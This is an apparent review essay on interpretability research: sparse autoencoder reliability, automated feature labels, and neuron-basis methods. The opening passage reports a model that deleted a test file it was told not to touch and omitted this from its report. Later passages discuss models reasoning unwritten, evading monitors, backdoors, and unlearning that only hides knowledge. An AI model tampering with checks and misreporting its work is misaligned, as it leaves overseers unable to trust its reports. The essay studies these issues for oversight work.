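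In another transcript the two sources disagreed. The model deleted a test file that it was told not to modify and didn't mention this in its report. The AV described thoughts about a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. An SAE feature for knowingly breaking rules fired, but no feature for being graded did. Anthropic trusts the AV here and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. This may be correct, since Kissane and colleagues showed that a dictionary can lack a feature for something the model represents. But if we treat agreement as confirmation and the lack of a matching SAE feature as a gap in the dictionary, no SAE result can count against the AV. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader affected what the model did in this case.

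### Claude Mythos 5.2 and reasoning that stays unwritten

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the successors to Mythos Preview on 9 November. They are two versions of one underlying model with different safeguards. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that, according to their system card, Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

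When a model writes down less of its reasoning, monitoring its internal activity becomes more valuable but also harder to check. Reviewers of Mythos Preview could usually compare a feature's name with what the model had written, and dismiss the feature's alarm if the two didn't match. Text descriptions of activations can partly make up for missing written reasoning, but they also need to be checked against something.

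Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its former main goal of fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring and investigations of misconduct. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, so a misnamed feature could lead to a wrong account of an incident.

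The team is also developing ways to read concepts without a dictionary of features. Its *Jacobian lens* uses derivatives, averaged over many token positions, to identify the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate matrix of derivatives to each, and learns to discount the clusters that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original did. They present this as an early result, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting.

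## Retrained and randomised dictionaries that earn equally good names

Every SAE feature comes from a training run that starts from random values. If another run on the same model produces different features with equally convincing names, the names may reflect the SAE more than the model. Researchers have tested this by retraining SAEs from new starting values and by randomising parts of the SAE, or the language model itself.

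### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data. They made up 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from 20 of them. Three of the four SAE types they trained recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features on each input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in a simpler version of the test.

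An SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong directions because a large dictionary offers so many to choose from. Suppose we draw 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and use them to approximate an unrelated vector. The closest direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with the vector, so subtracting the right multiple of it removes about 12% of the vector's squared length. If we repeat this 20 times on whatever is left, we explain about

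$$1 - (1 - 0.12)^{20} \approx 0.92$$

of the squared length without using a single correct direction. An SAE can't search this carefully because it picks all its features in one pass, but it can adjust its directions to the data.

The artificial features occurred independently of each other, unlike concepts in text. TopK also did best on a benchmark with correlated features, where the average cosine similarity between a true feature and the closest learned one was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on the sparsity setting, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other types.

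### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them with three baselines. Each baseline keeps part of the SAE at or near random values while the rest trains normally:

- *Frozen Decoder*: the feature directions are random and never change. The encoder learns when to use them.
- *Soft-Frozen Decoder*: the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
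- *Frozen Encoder*: a random encoder determines when each feature fires. The decoder learns what the feature should add.

The probing test measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as the language of a text, and guessing scores 0.5. In the causal editing test, a trained mask selects which features to swap between two inputs, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing what language it thinks Parisians speak. The score is the average of success at changing the target and success at leaving everything else alone. These are the results for one SAE type, BatchTopK, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

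| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs on probing (0.69 against 0.72), causal editing (0.73 against 0.72) and the accuracy of automatic labels (0.87 against 0.90). But no single baseline did this well on all three. The probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which also scored close to the trained SAE on labels. Across all models and layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even though each comparison used only three seeds.

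The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. Its directions can move partway towards a concept, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that they have practically no chance of reaching the direction of any given one. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 would mean that the SAE had learned a lot. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows only about 0.31. Under that limit, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of the performance didn't depend on the looser limit.

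Even an edit that does nothing should get an editing score of about 0.5, because it fails to change the target but leaves everything else alone. On Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored 0.53, and a failed baseline that explained none of the variance scored 0.49. The test could hardly have distinguished good features from bad ones on that model, which supports the researchers' criticism of current metrics.

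The researchers had GPT-4o-mini name 200 features from each SAE and score the names. It gave features in the partly frozen SAEs names such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". Even with a random encoder, about 30% of features had names that were right more than 70% of the time. Similarly, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that people could name random directions in BERT as easily as neurons.

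*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes in the abstract of its November 2026 version that today's SAEs don't reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The abstract on the ICML page concludes only that current metrics can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this narrower conclusion. If a test can't distinguish trained features from partly random ones, equal scores on it don't show that the trained features are bad. For the same reason, the researchers go too far when they call TopK's success on artificial data an artefact. They point out that frozen TopK SAEs also come close to trained ones on real activations, but those scores don't measure whether an SAE has found the right features.

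### Names for the features of an untrained model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether features are harder to name in a language model that hasn't learned any concepts. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters after replacing the models' weights with random numbers. In one version they kept the trained token embeddings, and in others they randomised those too. As a control, they ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, so the same token had a different embedding each time it occurred.

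Labels for 100 features from each SAE were scored by fuzzing. In the larger models, labels for the randomised versions scored about as well as those for the trained one, while labels for the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest models.

A random model can have nameable features because it still passes on information about its input words. Suppose an embedding is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix gives $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the directions but not $z$, so an SAE can still find a feature for each entry of $z$. Toy experiments suggested that random layers with nonlinear steps may also preserve this sparse structure, or even add to it. Heap and colleagues leave open whether their results come from preserved or added sparsity.

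"Fires on the word 'often'" could be an accurate name for a feature in a model with randomised weights. But the model writes nonsense, so it can't be using the feature to produce sensible text. A good label score therefore doesn't show that training gave the model a concept.

Features of the trained and random models differed in a way that the label scores didn't reflect. At every layer of the random models, a typical feature fired on one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers fired on a wider range. So a name for something that people can express in many words is harder to dismiss than a name for a single word. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

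### Training the same SAE again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and the same text, in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to get the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

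Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia-160M had 42% of their features in common, and two with about 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B had 30% in common. Training more SAEs slowly increased the share of features with a match. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight.

Unshared features had lower label scores on average, but some had excellent names. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 in a detection test. The feature paired with it in the other SAE fired on characters inside longer words, and the two directions had a similarity of only about 0.1. Someone who searched only the other SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

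Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have been too pessimistic about reproducibility. They report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on a language model's activations. That figure is the average similarity of paired directions, whereas Paulo and Belrose report the share of features above a threshold. If 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.98 and the rest 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but 40% of the features would not count as shared. Song and colleagues also found that explanations were more similar when consistency was higher. This matters to anyone reusing labels after retraining, because labels are expensive to produce.

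### Different features in the same subspace

A feature may fail to reappear because the new SAE missed that part of the activation space or divided it up differently. To find out which, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a matching decoder direction, meaning one with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. This is more encouraging than the 30% for the Llama SAEs, but the GPT-2 SAEs were smaller and the test did not include encoder vectors.

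Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones did. This was true even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features, to compensate for those features firing less than half as often.

The explanations of stable and unstable features also differed in wording. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of explanations of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their explanations alone with an accuracy of 0.88. A person choosing among labels therefore has some reason to be more suspicious of names that describe fragments of words.

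Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in another SAE, but the set of unstable features in each SAE covered much the same subspace. For example, suppose two SAEs each have three features in a plane, one with features at 0°, 120° and 240° and the other at 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can describe every point in the plane by adding positive amounts of two features. But each feature is 60° from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is too low to count as a match. People labelling the two dictionaries could therefore give accurate names to six different features that describe the same plane.

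Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect with artificial data. They trained SAEs on 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, however, the shared subspace had an effective dimension of more than 450, about 60% of the model's 768 dimensions, so two such subspaces would overlap a good deal by chance. The researchers say the mechanism may not explain every unstable feature.

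The type of SAE made a large difference, as a few of their results show:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60% | 4% |

ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible but reconstructed activations less well. JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, reconstructed them as well as TopK and had a third as many unstable features. Longer training also reduced the share of unstable features, but in the main TopK setting it had levelled off at about 8% by ten billion tokens.

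Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. Labels could still score highly, but the share of stable features fell sharply. Retraining an SAE can therefore reveal a problem that label scores do not. The researchers also used retraining as a partial remedy. They built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often across several SAEs, and after brief training it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

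### More data and changing names

Several popular tests are poor at detecting that a feature will change with further training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data from Gemma 2 2B with versions trained on 500 million tokens. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the 500-million-token version on reconstruction and single-feature probing, but the two shared only 2% of their features by Paulo and Belrose's definition. The share rose to 17% with 25 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the shares were 28%, 41% and 47%.

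Paired features often had different names unless their directions were very similar. In one pair, the first feature responded to medical topics such as cancer and the second to mathematical expressions, code and lists, so keeping the old label after retraining would have been wrong. In another pair, with a similarity above 0.8, both features responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

These SAEs may also have started from the same random values as each other, unlike those in the seed experiments. Two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with different starting values. If the starting values were the same, the figures may overstate how well a run with a new seed would reproduce the features.

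### Removing features for single words

Features that fire on a single word should be the easiest to compare between SAEs because there is little doubt about their names. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested such features in public SAEs for Gemma and Llama models. They selected features whose decoder direction pointed clearly towards one token's embedding, removed them one at a time, and measured the change in that token's logit. At 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and SAE, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed other features of similar strength.

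Selecting features that point towards a token could make this result almost automatic, so the researchers also compared them with features that had similar alignment. The effect was still significant in eight of nine settings, but it was small for features described as "necessary". For Gemma 2 2B with Gemma Scope, removing a feature lowered the token's logit by an average of 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last, which cuts the token's odds by about 2% and 23%. The researchers also measured the logit at the positions where the feature was active, usually on the word itself. Since a word rarely follows itself, the test is weak evidence about what the model normally uses the feature for.

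Cho and colleagues next measured how much information about the token remained right after they removed a feature. They applied the logit lens to the residual stream at the same layer to find the token's rank. They called the token recovered if its rank was no more than about twice what it had been, so a drop from 40th to 75th place would count. This happened for 96% to 98% of features with Llama Scope, compared with 62% to 71% with Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. Because no later layer had run at this point, the high figures mean only that the rest of the residual stream still pointed towards the token, not that another part of the model stepped in, as the word "recovered" suggests.

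The researchers tested Llama Scope only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model derived from it, so the experiments don't show that Llama Scope and Gemma Scope features behave differently "on the same base model", as the abstract says. The difference could come from the language model instead of the SAE. A better comparison uses two SAE families on Gemma 3 1B, where the recovery rate was 91% with Gemma Scope and 68% with BatchTopK. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the rates were nearly the same, at 71% and 68%. So the choice of SAE can change how much a feature with a given name matters, but it doesn't always.

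### One description among several, or the model's own units

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features a model truly uses. They think of finding features as looking for useful ways to divide the space, which can always be divided further. Leask and colleagues reached a similar view by varying dictionary size. On this view, we should ask which of two dictionaries is more useful for a given task, not which is correct.

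Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that models have units of their own. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set, and that different sums of this kind are always clearly distinguishable. They also assume that the inputs cover every combination of $K$ features at many different strengths. They prove that no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer features per input, and that any smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ features on some input.

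The "blue square" feature in Leask and colleagues' example can fully replace separate features for colour and shape only if blueness and squareness always have the same strength. If they vary independently, the activations fill a plane, and one direction covers only a line in it. The combined feature is then only an approximation, though it might still be good enough for an SAE to learn.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't show that such units exist, so they tested predictions from the theory. The theory predicts that larger SAEs should keep the most common units and add rarer ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE they tried, up to about 131,000 features. SAEs trained on different kinds of text should also share the units that are common in both. They shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most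 15%, and usually zero, for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions. Some general features disappeared in medium-sized SAEs and returned in the largest, which suggests that the losses from feature splitting may not be permanent.

This is good evidence that many features aren't accidents of one training run. But the researchers tested two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the results may not carry over to the residual stream of a chat model. The theory also doesn't cover every feature. It assumes that different sums of features are distinguishable, which fails for three directions in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240°, because equal amounts of them add up to zero. Such exceptions would explain why Gerasimov and colleagues found many stable features alongside a smaller group that changed from run to run. Some parts of the model's activation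 space may have natural units, while others have only regions.

The model may not use even a feature that recurs in every run, because SAEs learn from activations alone. Gerasimov and colleagues' removal experiment makes this less likely for stable features as a group, but anyone relying on a particular feature would still need to ablate it.

For steering, it may not matter which view is right. A direction that reliably makes a model more honest still works even if another SAE would not have found it. The question matters more to an auditor who reports that no deception feature fired during a suspicious conversation, because an SAE trained from a different seed might have had a deception feature that fired.

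## Neurons named by what they write rather than what makes them fire

Retraining an SAE can produce different features, but neurons are part of the model and stay the same. In late 2026, several researchers returned to neurons, which much of the field had abandoned, and paid more attention to what each one adds to the residual stream. Names based only on when neurons fire had done badly in an earlier test.

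### GPT-4's names for GPT-2 neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 paper by Jing Huang and colleagues, tested explanations that GPT-4 had written for 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL. These neurons were among the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had scored at least 0.8, which were supposed to be the best available.

For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and used each in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fit the explanation. The test was strict, since any activation above zero counted as firing. On average, neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fit their explanations, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit those explanations. The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse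 of the usual terms for a detector, because it treats the explanation as the prediction. A neuron explained as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

Among these 300 neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't mean a better result (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues show how a wrong explanation can score well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its explanation says "2000 and 2001". The original scoring used five top-activating passages and five random ones, so the error would show up only if a random passage contained "2001". If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five does is $1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$.

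Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons carry the concepts they are named for. If neurons named for years carry the year in "The year after 2023 is", then giving them the values they have on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. They ran this kind of test on neurons named for numbers, verbs, times and places, using tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming capitals. They ranked the neurons by the scores of their explanations and swapped the values of the top-ranked ones all at once. On most tasks, this worked no better than swapping the values of randomly chosen neurons, though neurons named for numbers did somewhat better.

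Neurons chosen because they fired on the right words in the test prompts had a much larger effect, so the model did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, and choosing neurons by name had missed them. But even in the first layer, it took hundreds of neurons, 20% of the layer, to account for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

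GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and both models and labelling methods have changed a lot since. The study is still useful mainly because it tests whether a name correctly describes when a neuron fires and, separately, what the neuron does.

### The vector a neuron adds

Interest in neurons had begun to return before November 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing *circuits*, the sets of components that account for a particular behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, then reexamined the reasons for giving up on neurons. They worked in the Anthropic Fellows Program and used open-weight models.

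In many current models, including Llama and Qwen, a neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream and uses the result to scale one fixed vector $w$. If we ignore normalisation,

$$a = \text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot h)\,(w_{\text{up}} \cdot h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + a\,w$$

The SiLU function is close to zero when its input is well below zero and roughly equal to its input when the input is large and positive, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative, so when the gate is open, the neuron adds a positive multiple of either $w$ or $-w$. Researchers call these two directions the neuron's *poles*. The text determines which pole is active and how strongly, but what the neuron adds always lies along the same line.

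To read $w$ as words, Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The logit lens reads a vector as if every layer stored concepts along the directions they have at the output. The J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers do to the vector. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) gives the definition for layer $\ell$:

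$$J_\ell = \text{mean}_{\,s \leq u}\left(\frac{\partial r_u}{\partial x_s}\right)$$

Here $x_s$ is the residual stream at token $s$ in layer $\ell$, and $r_u$ is the final residual stream at the same token or a later one. Averaging over many tokens and prompts gives one matrix $J_\ell$ per layer. Apart from normalisation, $W_U J_\ell w$ scores every word in the vocabulary by how much the neuron's vector $w$ tends to promote it. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

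### One neuron that adds "John" in two unrelated contexts

Shone and Dunlap's main example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It adds "John" on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Although it makes the same contribution to the output both times, someone looking at its inputs would see software security and the Bible and conclude that the neuron is polysemantic. Its automated label, which describes when it fires, doesn't mention John.

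The sign also matters in this example, because the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds $-w$. Suppose the lens gives $w$ a score of −0.4 for "John" and the activation is −5. The contribution to the logit is $(-5) \times (-0.4) = 2$, which multiplies the odds of "John" relative to an unaffected word by about 7.4. A person who read $w$ without checking the sign would find "John" near the bottom of the lens's list and give the neuron almost the opposite name.

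Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could do this only if its vector promoted both concepts, so the result means that most of the vectors they read had one recognisable theme. This supports naming neurons by output. It is also compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can do that and still promote one concept, as the John neuron does. However, the figure depends on the lens, because a part of a vector that doesn't correspond to recognisable words probably wouldn't be counted as a second concept.

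They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most of them. This is somewhat surprising because, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to match the output matrix. Neurons may still write along shared directions while attention and the token embeddings make the residual stream as a whole look different from layer to layer.

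Making a model get a fact wrong by switching neurons off usually required switching off many of them, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Huang and colleagues likewise failed to change an answer through any single neuron. An engineer could have correct names for all the neurons behind a fact and still find that switching off any one of them has no noticeable effect.

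### Detecting and steering with neurons

The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. Shone and Dunlap had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts. So even here, the J-lens readout of what a neuron writes only supplemented the description of when it fires.

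The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore still the better choice when examples are available, while neurons are more attractive when there are none, since they need no training. For steering, the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods, whereas SAE features chosen by label did much worse than most trained methods on AxBench. The two results aren't directly comparable, but choosing units partly by what they write probably explains at least some of the difference, since Arad and colleagues gained a lot by filtering features in a similar way.

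Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. This is easier than comparing two SAEs because no features need matching. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had trained into models, including backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. It also helped explain how "unlearning" works. Unlearning is training that tries to make a model forget something dangerous, and most of the methods they tested on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

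### Goodfire's measurements

Goodfire, whose SAE features appeared in the Llama deception studies, is now one of the main advocates of neurons. The company sells interpretability, so it stands to gain if models turn out to be easy to interpret. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata.

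*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical paper from Goodfire by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of what the expert neurons do therefore happens when they fire strongly, which is also when labels fit best.

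They then examined how many functions each neuron has. For each strong firing, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used its output, and grouped firings with similar circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Grouping firings by circuit is better than grouping them by the topic of the text, because passages on different topics can lead to the same computation.

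Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

- A judge model used a description to tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Using descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token recovered 73% of the damage from ablating it, as a share of the most that could be recovered.
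- Agents wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% probably overstates the advance on the 2023 results, because random text is an easy comparison and Goodfire's tests mostly leave out the weak activations that Huang and colleagues counted. The 73% is more impressive because mistakes matter more when the model depends on the activation. However, the simulation supplies only the neuron's activation, and the test still uses the neuron's real output vector, so a description could do well while being wrong about what the neuron writes.

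A comparison with random directions would show whether neurons should be treated differently from other directions. In the BERT study that examined neuron 221, people could name random directions just as easily as neurons. Tigges and colleagues rightly include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, but not for the headline figures of 95% and 73%. If agents could describe random combinations of neurons almost as well, those figures would reflect the agents' skill more than any property of neurons.

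### Whether superposition explains messy neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known polysemantic neurons. His view carries some weight because he co-wrote the work that made superposition prominent and helped start OpenAI's project to label GPT-2's neurons.

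Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer contained almost no neurons that people could interpret. He retrained it with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. If the neurons had been hard to interpret because the network had too many concepts for its size, they should have stayed that way in a network of the same size. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

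For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. In audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. OpenAI's 2023 project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata warns that his figures depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job. Some neurons appeared to have extra jobs because the tool used to study them looked only at the preceding text. For example, a Titanic neuron that seemed to fire on unrelated passages was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

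He attributes most of the remaining mess to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect new things related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This may well happen, but people also easily find connections between two things once they know that one neuron responds to both. One could check this by mixing the things each neuron later came to detect with those from other neurons, and having people rate how related they are without knowing which are real. Whatever the cause, a person who named this neuron "iy" would not expect it to fire on "do it yourself".

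The argument is partly about what superposition means. Bricken and colleagues' toy case already showed that a neuron can respond to several inputs without superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another way this can happen, in which concepts don't line up with individual neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two concepts along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. The directions are at right angles and there are no more concepts than dimensions, so there is no superposition, even though both neurons respond to both concepts.

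Clean neurons wouldn't disprove superposition. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or about 459,000 neurons, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If only a tenth of them wrote distinct concepts, there would be about 46,000 directions in that space, and they could not all be at right angles. If Cammarata and Shone and Dunlap are right about neurons, the residual stream almost certainly contains superposition. Their results would then support studying neurons, but they wouldn't show that directions in the residual stream need no untangling.

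*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, however, found that principal components gave more complete and interpretable explanations than neurons in the image model AlexNet. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could reply that it has the kind of architecture that produces messy neurons.

### Replies to Goodfire

The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and measured what share of neurons each had to keep to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The share fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number also rose with size in the three other dense (non-mixture-of-experts) model families.

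Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE used fewer than 300 features per token at one layer, although its reconstruction was much less accurate. Even if every neuron had a perfect name, a person would have to read far more names with neurons than with SAE features to follow what the model did on one token.

inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that included, the same model keeps 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. Part of the neatness may come from the router as well. Expert neurons look selective partly because they see only the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. The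 post doesn't report this test for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token. These results weaken the claim about sparsity but don't test the names, and inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90%.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but asks whether it serves the field's original purpose. Researchers wanted to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations, so it matters which prompts they use to test neurons. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts an auditor cares about.

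One commenter on Africa's summary of the essay (*David Africa's Shortform*, 2026) was more enthusiastic and expected that researchers could now trace circuits in the original network without first training a replacement for its MLPs. That seems right for circuits, where Arora and colleagues had already reported good results.

### What an output name leaves open

Naming a neuron by its output avoids the problem that top examples can change with the dataset, as they did for neuron 221. A neuron's output vector is the same whatever text the researchers use. Output-based descriptions of SAE features have the same advantage until someone retrains the SAE.

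The translation into words is less stable. *MicroLens* (2026) notes that researchers estimate the J-lens once, on web text, so its average may not suit chats or code. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some token positions contribute very noisy derivatives. If 1% of positions had derivatives 200 times the usual size, they could contribute twice as much to the average as all the others combined. Their J++ lens reduces this problem and filters out spurious words. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), another variant, the R-lens, can change which directions stand out, especially in early layers. The same neuron could therefore get different names from different lenses. Before relying on a name, one could check that several lenses produce it and that ablating the neuron makes the words it supposedly promotes less likely.

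Naming a neuron for its output also doesn't tell anyone when it will fire. "John" is the right name for what neuron 2760 writes, but someone who switched it off to stop a model from discussing password crackers could also make the model worse at naming the author of a Gospel. Knowing what makes a neuron fire matters even more for monitoring, because a monitor relies on the neuron firing when the thing it is meant to detect is present.

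The difficulty is greatest for concepts that describe conduct, such as deception. A neuron that promotes "lie" and "deceive" helps the model write about deception. But when a model playing a secret Fascist claims "I am a Liberal", the neurons that produce the lie would presumably promote "Liberal", and "Liberal" would be their accurate output name. Someone who searched the output names for "deception" would find the first kind of neuron but could miss every neuron that produced the lie.
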